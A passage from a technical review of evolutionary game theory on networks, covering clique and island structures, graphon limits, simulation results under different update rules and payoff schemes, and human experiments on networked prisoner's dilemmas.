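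Clustering also disappears as degree grows. Let m be the fraction of links that join players with different strategies. If payoffs have no influence and every player has very many neighbours, Kitching and Galla's second equation reduces to

m' = m[1 − m/(2x(1 − x))].

The fraction m therefore approaches 2x(1 − x), its value in a well-mixed population, within a few generations. In the simulations of 10,000 players who needed at least one role model, the average degree affected only how fast the population reached its final state.

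However, pair approximation does not account for a player's position in the network, which can matter a great deal even when the network is dense.

### Two cliques

Two complete graphs (cliques) of 50 players each can be joined by removing one link from each and adding two links that pair the players who lost a neighbour in one clique with those who lost one in the other. Every player still has 49 neighbours, almost half the population, but only 2 of the 2,450 links connect the cliques.

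Suppose two large cliques of this kind play Skyrms's stag hunt, with 90% stag hunters in one clique and 50% in the other. The threshold is 75%, so the first clique goes to all stag and the second to all hare. The population then remains split for a long time, with an average payoff of 3.5. The replicator equation uses the overall share of 70%, so it predicts that everyone ends up hunting hare, with a payoff of 3. Larger cliques give each player more neighbours but don't remove the division.

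With N = 100 and k = 49, the critical ratio for cooperation is 2,401 for both the two-clique graph and, by the general formula, a random regular graph, so the ratio cannot be used to detect the division. The values match because the formula assumes extremely weak selection. A lineage in the two-clique graph crosses between the cliques about once in 1,225 generations, and in the weak-selection limit the strategies' shares change even more slowly. Under stronger selection, each clique settles on a strategy before much copying happens between them.

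Allen and colleagues study the same situation with islands, giving links within an island weight 1 and links between islands a small weight m. As m goes to zero, the threshold for equal islands depends on how many islands there are.

| 100 players divided into | (b/c)* with very weak links between islands |
|---|---|
| 1 island of 100 | −99 |
| 2 islands of 50 | 2,401 |
| 4 islands of 25 | 45 |
| 10 islands of 10 | 10.8 |
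| 20 islands of 5 | 4.3 |

These are the thresholds of regular graphs in which each player's neighbours are the others on its island. For two equal islands with any m, the threshold is

(b/c)* = (N − 2 + Nm)²/[4(1 − Nm)],

which is positive only if m < 1/N. All of a player's links to the other island together must therefore weigh less than half of one link at home. Unequal sizes also hurt. With very weak links and islands of 55 and 45 players, no benefit is large enough.

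An isolated clique of 50 players has a threshold of −49, so neither clique could support cooperation alone, but the two can when joined. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) examine this effect in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* for many kinds of connection, including rings of cliques and cliques that meet through one or two intermediary "brokers".

Communities also make it hard to describe a whole network with one equation. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) considers regular communities with different degrees and few links between them. It proposes an equation that uses the weighted average of the communities' altered payoffs and a single share x for the entire network. Suppose half the players are in a community with k = 3 and half in one with k = 9, and they play the donation game with b = 5 and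 c = 1 under death-birth updating. The cooperators' advantage is 1.5 in the first community and −0.51 in the second. The average is positive, so the single equation predicts cooperation everywhere. But if copying between the communities is slow compared with selection, cooperators win in the first and die out in the second. The averaged equation assumes that the shares in the two communities stay close to each other.

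### Evenly spread links

The two-clique graph lacks a property called quasi-randomness. In a quasi-random graph, the number of links between any two large groups of players is about what it would be if all the graph's links were placed at random. Random placement would put about 1,237 links between the two halves of the two-clique graph, which has 2.

Keliger (2021) proves in *Markov processes on quasi-random graphs* that, over a fixed period, the process on large graphs is guaranteed to converge to the well-mixed equation if and only if the graphs are quasi-random. The average degree must also grow without bound, so no fixed number of neighbours is enough. For N players, the error is of order 1/√N plus the largest departure from evenly spread links. For random graphs and random regular graphs, it is of order 1/√(average degree). A population of a million in which each player has 10,000 random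 neighbours, or 1% of the population, would therefore deviate by something like 1%.

Keliger's theorem covers processes in which a player's rate of change is a linear function of its neighbourhood, such as the spread of an infection or copying without regard to payoffs. Copying that depends on payoffs is not linear, so the theorem is only a guide for games. Two papers from 2020 allow the rate to depend nonlinearly on the mix of neighbours, which is enough to cover Kitching and Galla's rule. *Mean field limit of local density-dependent Markov processes on weighted Erdos-Renyi graphs* proves convergence to the well-mixed equation for sufficiently dense random graphs, and *Local-density dependent Markov processes on graphons with epidemiological applications* treats dense graphs whose links are unevenly spread. Neither paper covers rules that compare a player's payoff with a neighbour's, because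 the neighbour's payoff depends on its own neighbours.

A graphon is the limit of a sequence of ever larger dense graphs. If the players are arranged along a line from 0 to 1, the graphon W(u, v) is the density of links between players near u and players near v. For a complete graph, W is 1 everywhere. For a graph with half of all possible links, chosen at random, W is 1/2 everywhere. The two large cliques also have half of all possible links, but their graphon is 1 on two squares along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

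In the limit, each position u has its own share x(u) and its own equation, in which the average share among the neighbours of u replaces the overall share. If W is constant, every position has the same average, and one equation describes the whole population. For the two cliques, there are two separate equations.

The replicator equation can also hold on an uneven graphon if every position starts with the same share of each strategy and payoffs are averaged per game. All neighbourhoods then have the same mix of strategies, and in the infinite limit they keep it. If both cliques begin with 70% stag hunters, both go to all hare, as the equation predicts. Randomly assigning strategies to players in a dense network therefore keeps its divisions from affecting the dynamics at first, but in a finite population, chance differences between the cliques can later let the divisions affect them.

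When the average degree stays bounded, the graphon limit fails, and the 2020 paper describes the correct limit as an open question. For death-birth games, Chen's theorem gives the correct limit for the graphs and selection strengths it covers.

### Results that need no even spread

Some conclusions from the complete graph still hold when players have far fewer neighbours. If a mutant's relative fitness r doesn't depend on what the others do, then under birth-death updating it takes over with the same probability on every regular graph as in a well-mixed population. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) use this probability, (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N), as their baseline in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*. For r = 1.5 and 100 players it is one-third, even on a ring, where each player has only two neighbours.

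Pecho and colleagues change the rule so that reproducing individuals, which they call replacers, never waste an offspring on a neighbour of their own type if one of the other type is available. On a complete graph a single invading replacer with relative fitness r then takes over a population of replacers with probability

1/(1 + 1/r)^(N − 1).

On any graph in which every individual has at least D neighbours, the probability is at most 1/(1 + 1/r)^D. For r = 1.5 and 100 individuals, it is about 10⁻²² on a complete graph and at most about 10⁻¹¹ if everyone has 49 neighbours. The bound applies to two cliques as well as to a random graph, because any of an early invader's many neighbours can replace it.

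When each individual has few neighbours, the arrangement of the network matters. In simulations with r = 1.5 and 100 individuals, each with four neighbours, the invader took over less than 0.2% of the time on a square grid but more than 7% of the time on a chain of small clusters.

### Nodes that hold a mixture of strategies

So far each node has held one player with one strategy. *A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players* (Madeo and Mocenni, 2013) instead puts an infinite population inside each node. Its members play against members of neighbouring nodes but reproduce only within their own. A node can also represent one person with a mixed strategy, in which case the share of its population using each action is the probability that the person plays it.

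Let x_v be the share of strategy A in node v, and let y_v be the weighted average of that share over the neighbouring nodes. For two strategies their equation is

x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v)[π_A(y_v) − π_B(y_v)],

one equation for each node. It needs no limit of many nodes and works for any network. Madeo and Mocenni recover the standard replicator equation if all nodes have the same payoff table, average their payoffs and start with the same mixture. All the x_v then stay equal, so y_v = x_v everywhere and the network drops out.

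The simulations use networks of six nodes. In one coordination game, both players earn 1 if they choose the same strategy and 0 otherwise. On a star (a hub linked to five outer nodes), the hub starts at 99% B and the outer nodes at 99% A. The hub faces almost only A and the outer nodes almost only B, so both sides shift until they meet at an even mixture. Raising the payoff between two B-players from 1 to 1.1 is enough to move all six nodes to B.

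Madeo and Mocenni also find that cooperation often survives in a prisoner's dilemma when the nodes start with different mixtures. Their payoffs are R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0, so a cooperator whose partners all defect gains nothing by switching to defection. In the donation game, cooperation would disappear on every network, because both strategies receive the same benefits from the neighbours, so cooperating yields c less than defecting in every node.

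Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Tanaka (2025), in *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications*, extend the idea to a continuum of types, each with its own distribution over a continuous range of actions. They prove that their equation has exactly one solution if payoffs are bounded and do not change abruptly as the population changes. A graphon fits this form when a player's type is its position on the line and its payoff depends on the positions it is linked to. As in the finite model, players copy only others of their own type, so the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation when all types have the same payoffs and the same initial distribution.

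In these models, a complete graph alone is not enough to recover the standard replicator equation. Suppose many nodes, all linked to each other, play Skyrms's stag hunt, and half of them start at 90% stag and half at 50%. Every node faces an average of about 70% stag, so stag hunting declines in all of them, as it does in a well-mixed population. But the average of x_v(1 − x_v) over the nodes is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a single mixed population at 70%, so the average share of stag initially declines at 81% of the speed given by the replicator equation.

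## Strong selection and unequal numbers of neighbours

The equations for sparse graphs apply when payoffs have only a small effect on copying, and most of them also require every player to have the same number of neighbours. Outside those limits, researchers mainly run simulations and compare the results with the well-mixed outcome. They usually use proportional imitation, in which a player looks at one random neighbour and copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. On a large complete graph, this rule gives the replicator equation. *Evolutionary game theory* points out that only simulations with this rule isolate the effect of the network, because with any other rule both the network and the rule differ from those behind the replicator equation.

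Most of these simulations fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary the other two payoffs. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if T > 1 and S < 0, a snowdrift game if T > 1 and S > 0, and a stag hunt if T < 1 and S < 0. In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the interior rest point is x* = S/(S + T − 1).

### Cooperators on a square grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid where each player has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. They set S = 0 and T between 1 and 2, on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. After each round, all players simultaneously update, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, a rule known as unconditional imitation. The replicator equation predicts that cooperators die out at every T above 1, but on the grid they survived at values of T well above 1.

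*Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) explains this by counting payoffs along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. A defector on the border has three and earns 3T. If T < 5/3, the border defectors copy the cooperators opposite, who earned more, and the border advances by one row per round. Above 5/3 the border stops, and it retreats only when T exceeds 8/3, because each border cooperator also has neighbours behind it who earn 8.

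The same count gives the condition T − S < 5/3 for other payoffs. In the donation game, the border cooperator earns 5b − 8c and the border defector 3b, so the cooperators advance if b/c > 4. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, cooperators would need b/c > 8 on a large random regular graph with eight neighbours per node.

Szabó and Tőke used the Fermi rule instead, on grids of up to 1,000 × 1,000 players with four neighbours each. Cooperators survived up to T = 1.85 at β = 10 and up to T = 1.66 at β = 2. But players in this model also play against themselves, which earns each cooperator an extra 1 and each defector nothing. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, cooperators without self-play survive only up to T = 1.07 at β = 2.5.

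Self-play also changes the well-mixed baseline. If each player played four random strangers and itself, a cooperator would earn 4x + 1 on average and a defector 4Tx. Cooperators would earn more than defectors when rare, and their share would settle at 1/[4(T − 1)], or 29% at T = 1.85. The grid has no cooperators left at that value of T, so it reduces cooperation relative to this baseline. On a large complete graph, self-play makes practically no difference.

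In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli simulated the snowdrift game on a grid with eight neighbours per player, using proportional imitation and S = 2 − T. The replicator equation predicts a stable share of 2 − T cooperators for these payoffs. The share on the grid was higher than this at low T and lower at medium and high T. Hauert and Doebeli argued that the game's payoffs prevent cooperators from forming large compact clusters.

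Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, doubted this explanation. A prisoner's dilemma with S just below zero and a snowdrift game with S just above zero have almost the same payoffs, so clusters should not behave very differently in them. The two models also had different update rules. When *Evolutionary game theory* compares both games under both rules, the grid affects them in similar ways as long as the rule is the same. In the snowdrift game, the grid stops helping at T ≈ 1.7 under unconditional imitation and at T ≈ 1.15 under proportional imitation. It therefore helps if the well-mixed share of cooperators is above about 30% under the first rule, but only if it is above about 85% under the second. (The weak-selection formula for the Fermi rule on random regular graphs puts the changeover at T = 1.5.)

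### Few neighbours, triangles and update rules

Roca and colleagues compared a complete graph, random regular graphs with k = 4, 6 and 8, and two-dimensional lattices with the same numbers of neighbours. Comparing the complete graph with the random regular graphs shows the effect of having a few fixed neighbours, and comparing the random regular graphs with the lattices shows the effect of spatial arrangement at equal k.

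The main difference between a lattice and a random regular graph is the number of triangles. The clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, is 0 on the lattice with k = 4, 0.4 with k = 6 and 0.43 with k = 8, and it is close to 0 on large random regular graphs. Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, for 10,000 generations, and averaged 100 runs for each of 1,681 combinations of S and T.

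| Update rule | Random regular graph, compared with the complete graph | Lattice with triangles, compared with a random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Slightly more cooperation in the stag hunt, slightly less in the snowdrift game | Much more in the stag hunt, somewhat less in the snowdrift game |
| Copying a neighbour or oneself in proportion to payoff | Very little effect | Somewhat more in the stag hunt |
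| Unconditional imitation | More in the stag hunt, a little more in the prisoner's dilemma | Almost full cooperation in the stag hunt, clearly more in the other two games |

Under every rule, results on the lattice without triangles (k = 4) were close to those on a random regular graph. In the prisoner's dilemma, only unconditional imitation substantially helped cooperators.

Roca and colleagues explain the effect of triangles by the share of cooperators among a player's own neighbours, which varies from player to player on a lattice. In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the threshold is 65%, so the replicator equation predicts that cooperators die out if they start as half the population. With eight neighbours, however, about one player in seven starts with at least six cooperating neighbours, which is above the threshold. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappear, while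 those with many convert the defectors around them. In a simulation on the lattice with k = 8 and proportional imitation, cooperators took over the whole population.

Triangles help a cluster of cooperators keep growing because a defector who copies a cooperator is then also likely to be a neighbour of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours. The new cooperator therefore also has a high local share of cooperators. In the snowdrift game, a high local share has the opposite effect because defectors earn more once cooperators are common. The population settles when the local share around cooperators and their neighbours is near x*. Because cooperators are clustered, the overall share is then below x*.

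Under unconditional imitation, the results differ from those of the replicator equation even when every player has many neighbours. Roca and colleagues' later review reports that, on random regular graphs, the rule's effect on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game grows with k. The reason is clearest on the complete graph, where everyone would copy the same top scorer and the whole population would have one strategy after a single round. In a snowdrift game that starts with 50% cooperators, everyone would end up cooperating if x* is above 50% and defecting if it is below, whereas the replicator equation predicts coexistence in both cases.

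Instead of copying their neighbours, players can choose the best reply to them, as Blume's players usually do. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) examines this rule, and *Evolutionary game theory* concludes that it removes almost all effects of the network. The exception is the stag hunt on lattices, where cooperation spreads more easily than in a well-mixed population if fewer than half the players cooperate at the start, and less easily if more than half do. This also happens on lattices without triangles.

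Some earlier disagreements came from how the simulations were run. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance found in 1993 that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games disappeared if players updated one at a time instead of all at once. Roca and colleagues confirmed this but found that, under unconditional imitation, the timing mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Under proportional imitation it made almost no difference. They also rejected Hauert's earlier finding that the benefits of a lattice hardly depend on the update rule, because his simulations stopped after 48 generations and populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

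The number of neighbours matters in a prisoner's dilemma on a ring as well. With k = 2 and S = 0, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 and the defector earns at least T, so cooperators eventually die out under any rule that favours higher payoffs. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2005) linked players on a ring to more distant neighbours and used proportional imitation. Cooperators could survive when each player had between 4 and about 64 neighbours, but the range of T that allowed this shrank as k grew. With more neighbours, the outcome was the same as in a well-mixed population.

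### Noise and overlapping triangles

Under the Fermi rule, cooperators can do best on a square grid when copying is neither very accurate nor very noisy. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki simulated grids of up to 2,000 × 2,000 players with k = 4, S practically zero, summed payoffs and no self-play, and measured the highest T at which cooperators survive. In a well-mixed population, the tanh equation gives a limit of 1 at every β, because defectors always earn more. On the grid, the limit is highest at β ≈ 3 and falls to 1 as β goes to zero or infinity. At T = 1.03, cooperators survive only if β is between about 0.9 and 12.

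Other networks with four neighbours per player behave differently. In the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch only at their corners, each player belongs to two triangles.

| Network with k = 4 | Clustering coefficient | Highest T for cooperators as noise vanishes | Most favourable β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 0 | 1 | about 3 |
| Cliques of four, joined by single links | 1/2 | 1 | about 3 |
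| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | as high as possible |

The network of cliques has the highest clustering coefficient but gives almost the same results as the grid, so the number of triangles alone does not explain the differences. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperators survive without noise only if overlapping triangles connect the whole network.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* shows how cooperation spreads from one triangle to the next. Suppose the three players of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2 and each adjacent defector earns T, so one of these defectors soon copies a cooperator. The remaining defector in its triangle then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the cooperator at the corner shared by the two triangles earns 3. If T < 3/2, the remaining defector is likely to switch too, which completes another triangle of cooperators.

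In the network of cliques, this process stalls at the first step. A clique of cooperators can convert a defector at the end of an outside link, but the new cooperator earns only 1, from that link. The three defectors in its own clique each earn T from it, so it soon switches back.

On the kagome lattice, growing chains of cooperating triangles run into each other, and a defector caught between two chains can exploit both. *Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006) finds that cooperators do better on a random network of corner-sharing triangles, which has almost no loops longer than the triangles themselves. Triangles lose their advantage when noise is high, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that cooperation for k = 4 is then highest on random regular graphs.

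These results also show that pair approximation, which gives the replicator equation on graphs under weak selection, can fail. For the square grid, it predicts that the limit on T rises to 2 as noise vanishes, but in simulations the limit falls to 1. Approximations that track blocks of four or nine players correctly predict the fall to 1.

Lowering β weakens the effect of a lattice in other games too. Roca and colleagues found that on the lattice with k = 8, the Fermi rule at β = 10 gave results similar to proportional imitation. As β fell to 0.1, the outcomes moved towards those of a well-mixed population, and the lattice no longer had opposite effects on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

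### Networks with hubs

In many real networks, most people have few links and a few people, the hubs, have very many. Scale-free networks are a standard model of this pattern. They are often built by adding players one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to players who already have many links. In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported high levels of cooperation on such networks, even at values of T where cooperators die out on regular graphs. In their model, each player's payoff was the sum of the payoffs from all of its games.

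Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, tested how much this depends on summing payoffs. They simulated 5,000 to 50,000 players with four neighbours on average, using S = 0 and a version of proportional imitation. With summed payoffs, cooperators dominated for every T between 1 and 2. With payoffs averaged per neighbour, cooperators were nearly extinct above T = 1.2, about the same as on regular graphs.

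On a complete graph, summing payoffs instead of averaging them acts only like stronger selection and cannot change who earns more. When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, a hub can have the highest total payoff in its neighbourhood even if its average payoff is low.

On a star network, the hub can decide the outcome. *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation* (Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2008) analyses this case for proportional imitation with summed payoffs. Suppose the hub has 100 outer neighbours, each linked only to it, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.1. If the hub and 11 outer players cooperate, the hub earns 11 − 8.9 = 2.1, while each defecting neighbour earns 1.5. The defectors therefore copy the hub, whose payoff rises with each new cooperator, and everyone ends up cooperating. If the hub defects at the start, everyone ends up defecting.

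With averaged payoffs, the cooperating hub earns at most 1 per game, while a defecting neighbour earns 1.5. Even if the star has only one defector, the hub eventually copies it, and the rest of the star then switches to defection.

In a larger network with summed payoffs, a hub's neighbours tend to copy it. This raises the payoff of a cooperating hub by surrounding it with cooperators, but it leaves a defecting hub surrounded by defectors and earning almost nothing. When a defecting hub compares payoffs with a cooperating one, it switches to cooperation, and its neighbours follow. In one of Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, at T = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 generations, and cooperation then rose sharply.

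Szolnoki and colleagues also tried mixtures of total and average payoffs. Cooperation fell steadily as averaging gained weight. Cooperators still held most hubs even when totals counted for very little, but they lost them to defectors more often. Under any mixture, strategies spread mainly from players with many neighbours to players with few. This direction reversed only with full averaging.

Floría and colleagues prove that, on one specially built network, a cooperating hub and a defecting hub keep their strategies forever while the players linked to both keep switching.

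The benefit also depends on the game. In the star, 35 outer players must cooperate at the start if S is −0.5, compared with 11 if S is −0.1. *Evolutionary game theory* reports simulations with 10,000 players, eight neighbours on average, summed payoffs and proportional imitation. As degrees became more unequal, cooperation rose clearly in the snowdrift game but much less in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. According to the review, this is because a cooperator gains from every neighbour, including defectors, if S is positive, so having more neighbours always raises its payoff. Under the Fermi rule, this effect also shrinks as β falls.

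*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) also shows that adding the same amount to every payoff can change the outcome when players sum their payoffs and have different numbers of neighbours. This change does not affect the replicator equation. For example, suppose two linked hubs play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. One cooperates and has 29 other neighbours, all cooperators. The other defects and has 49 other neighbours, all defectors.

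| | Cooperating hub (30 links) | Defecting hub (50 links) |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, total | 28 | 2 |
| Same game with 2 added to every payoff, total | 88 | 102 |
| Donation game, average | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Same game with 2 added, average | 2.93 | 2.04 |

With total payoffs, the added 2 reverses which hub copies the other. High cooperation on scale-free networks therefore depends partly on setting P to zero. Average payoffs avoid this sensitivity to added constants but remove the hubs' advantage. The 2009 paper proposes a third scheme that is also unaffected by added constants, and finds that it supports cooperation on scale-free networks less than totals do but more than averages do.

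The difference between using total and average payoffs shrinks as networks become denser. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started simulations with only defectors and let cooperators appear by mutation. Cooperation was much higher with total payoffs than with average payoffs. As the average number of neighbours increased, cooperation fell with total payoffs and rose with average payoffs.

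### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of these simulations, which goes back to Nowak and May, is that network structure promotes cooperation in general. The success of cooperators on scale-free networks strengthened this view. Roca and colleagues argue instead that the effect of structure depends on the game, the update rule and the details of the network. The table compares the main evidence for the first reading with the results of changing one feature of the model.

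| Evidence that structure promotes cooperation | What changes the result |
|---|---|
| Cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid (Nowak and May) | With the other copying rules that Roca and colleagues tested, the benefit nearly disappears |
| Cooperators survive up to T = 1.85 under the Fermi rule (Szabó and Tőke) | Without self-play the limit is 1.07 at β = 2.5 |
| A grid raises cooperation in snowdrift games under unconditional imitation | Under proportional imitation, it lowers cooperation at most values of T |
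| Cooperators dominate scale-free networks (Santos and Pacheco) | With averaged payoffs they are nearly extinct above T = 1.2 |

The second reading fits this evidence better, because it also explains why apparently similar models gave opposite results. Some effects still held across several update rules. Lattices with triangles helped cooperators in the stag hunt under all the copying rules that Roca and colleagues compared. Unequal degrees helped cooperators in the snowdrift game under several update rules, provided that payoffs were summed over neighbours.

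### Unequal degrees in recent work

According to Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, the consensus in research on weak selection is that unequal degrees suppress cooperation. This contrasts with the scale-free simulations, but Wang's model uses averaged payoffs, which remove most of the hubs' advantage. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) finds that among networks with an average of four neighbours, those with more unequal degrees have a higher critical benefit-to-cost ratio. The ratio falls if each link is weighted in inverse proportion to the product of the two players' degrees, so that links between well-connected players count less.

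The star is an extreme case. Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs and weak selection, its critical ratio is infinite, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio becomes finite if players sometimes play a snowdrift game instead of the donation game. On a complete graph of 100 players, the same change lets a large enough benefit favour cooperation, as long as the donation game makes up less than about 98.5% of the games.

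Wang lets players differ in how many neighbours they consult when copying and in how much weight they give their current strategy. On scale-free networks, cooperation becomes easier if hubs consult more neighbours. It also becomes easier if hubs give their own strategy more weight than others do, provided that players on average give theirs substantial weight. The opposite assignments make cooperation harder. On regular networks, how these weights are distributed makes no difference.

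Unequal numbers of neighbours can also help cooperation if they occur in the network for copying instead of the network for playing. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) measures this inequality as the average of k² divided by the square of the average k, where k is a player's number of neighbours. The measure is 1 on a regular graph and 1.25 if half the players have two neighbours and half have six. A higher value in the copying network lowers the critical ratio under both death-birth updating and imitation. This pattern held for five types of playing network, including contact networks from an office and among students.

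*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) finds that unequal numbers of neighbours make it easier for cooperators to become the majority, though this effect can be weaker under strong selection, especially when players have many neighbours. But when mutation is frequent, no strength of selection favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on these networks.

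In the model of Russell and colleagues, where links between cooperative players strengthen quickly, stronger selection does not reduce final cooperation if b is at least 3c and enough players cooperate at the start. On the complete graph, only low levels of cooperation emerge, and only when selection is very weak and most players start as cooperators.

How payoffs are counted can affect where new strategies first appear. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) considers mutations that occur at birth. With summed payoffs, well-connected cooperators in an all-cooperator population reproduce more than others, so a new defector is more likely to appear next to a hub. The size of this effect depends on the strength of selection. On a complete graph with equal links, it doesn't matter where the first defector appears.

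## Experiments that compare networks with mixed groups of people

Whether a network helps cooperators depends on how players copy one another, and a model has to assume a copying rule. Several research groups have therefore paid people to play a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Players choose one action towards all their neighbours, and after each round they see what each neighbour did and earned. In one treatment, players keep the same neighbours throughout. In the control treatment, a computer moves everyone to a new position after each round, so players meet only k others per round but cannot form lasting clusters. The control corresponds to the random-matching version of a well-mixed population.

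Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, placed students on many small grids. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, copied the layout of Nowak and May's simulations on a single larger grid. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish high schools and added a network with hubs. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the b/c > k rule on rings, with students in a laboratory and with online workers.

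| Experiment | Players and network | Payoffs | Rounds (fixed; reshuffled) | Cooperation, fixed | Cooperation, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, in grids of 16, k = 4 | R = 30, S = 0, T = 40, P = 10 cents | 25; 25 | 70% at first, 27% on average | 71% at first, about 25% on average |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169, one grid, k = 8 | R = 7, T = 10, S = P = 0 cents | 47 and 58; 60 | Above 50%, falling to about 20% | About 20% throughout |
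| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625, one grid, k = 4 | R = 7, T = 10, S = P = 0 units | 51; 59 | 60%, falling to about 30% | About 30% from the start |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 604, one network with hubs, k from 2 to 16 | Same | 51; 59 | Nearly identical to the grid | Nearly identical to the grid |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109, in rings of about 8, k = 2 | b/c = 6 | 50; 50 | 76% in rounds 26–50 | 58% in rounds 26–50 |
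| Rand and colleagues, online | 1,163, in rings of about 24, k = 2, 4 or 6 | b/c = 2, 4 or 6 | 15; 15 | Last round: 53% if b/c > k, 36% otherwise | Last round: 42% (run only for b/c > k) |

(The percentages for the rings come from applying the paper's regressions to a session of average size. The averages for the small grids follow from the counts of decisions and from the players' median earnings.)

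Cooperation was clearly higher with fixed neighbours only on the rings. The replicator equation predicts that cooperation disappears in all these games, but it persisted even in the reshuffled groups. In the two-person games of *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), which had no network, people cooperated 29% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, where the equilibrium prediction is zero, but somewhat less than predicted in snowdrift games and stag hunts.

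### Do people follow the Fermi rule?

In the fixed groups, Traulsen and colleagues recorded 5,760 decisions to keep or change a strategy. They compared each player with the best-paid neighbour who used the opposite strategy and found that players switched more often the further ahead that neighbour was. The best-fitting Fermi curve has β = 1.20 ± 0.25, apparently per euro. At this value, a player has a 77% chance of switching if the neighbour earned one euro more and a 23% chance if the neighbour earned one euro less.

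The fit differs from the textbook Fermi rule in three ways. First, it compares each player with the best-paid neighbour of the opposite type, whereas the Fermi rule uses a random neighbour. Second, cooperators and defectors seem to follow different curves. Third, at equal payoffs, these curves give a 53% chance that a cooperator switches to defection and a 31% chance that a defector switches to cooperation, whereas the Fermi rule gives 50% for both. With such a bias, cooperation would decline even if both strategies earned the same, so a population's rest points would differ from those of the replicator equation.

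The third departure is the largest. Players often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours used, so they could not have been copying a neighbour. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators did this 28% of the time (45 cases), and defectors surrounded by defectors 25% of the time (1,400 cases). Traulsen and colleagues call this exploration. It corresponds to mutation in the models, but its rate was much higher than in most of them.

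In the reshuffled groups, a cooperator earns about 70 cents less per round than a defector it has just played, because it pays 10 cents in each of four games and gives the defector 30 cents. With β = 1.2, the tanh equation would take cooperation from 70% to below 1% in about 14 rounds, but a curve fitted to the actual data still gives about 11% in round 25. Copying by payoff explains why cooperation falls, but exploration keeps it from disappearing.

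*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same data and found no significant difference between the fixed and reshuffled groups in how people changed strategy. It also tested whether people copy the best-paid neighbour. About 75% of choices matched that neighbour's last action, but defection was nearly always the best-paid action, so defecting for any reason usually produced a match. Randomly reassigning the players' neighbourhoods in the data lowered the match rate only slightly, though by more than chance would explain. The 2010 experiment on a 13 × 13 grid found no more imitation than chance would produce.

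Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that neighbours' payoffs did not help to predict a player's next action, although players could see them on screen. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* suggests that people do use such information. In its 50-round games on 4 × 4 grids, some groups saw their neighbours' payoffs and others saw only their actions. Players who saw payoffs copied more successful neighbours, and did so more when the difference in payoffs was larger. Copying by payoff therefore seems to be one influence on people's choices, and its strength varies between experiments.

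### Payoffs above and below the threshold

Rand and colleagues explain most of the earlier null results by the choice of payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues' game is a donation game with b/c = 3 and 10 cents added to every payoff. Each player had four neighbours, so the b/c > k rule predicts no benefit from the grid. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) used an effective b/c of 2.67 with five neighbours and found that the shape of the network made no significant difference.

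Although the game with payoffs of 7 and 10 is not a donation game, the structure coefficient σ gives an equivalent condition. Cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over if 7σ > 10. Under death-birth updating in a large population, this requires fewer than 5.67 neighbours. The 13 × 13 grid has eight neighbours, so it does not meet the condition.

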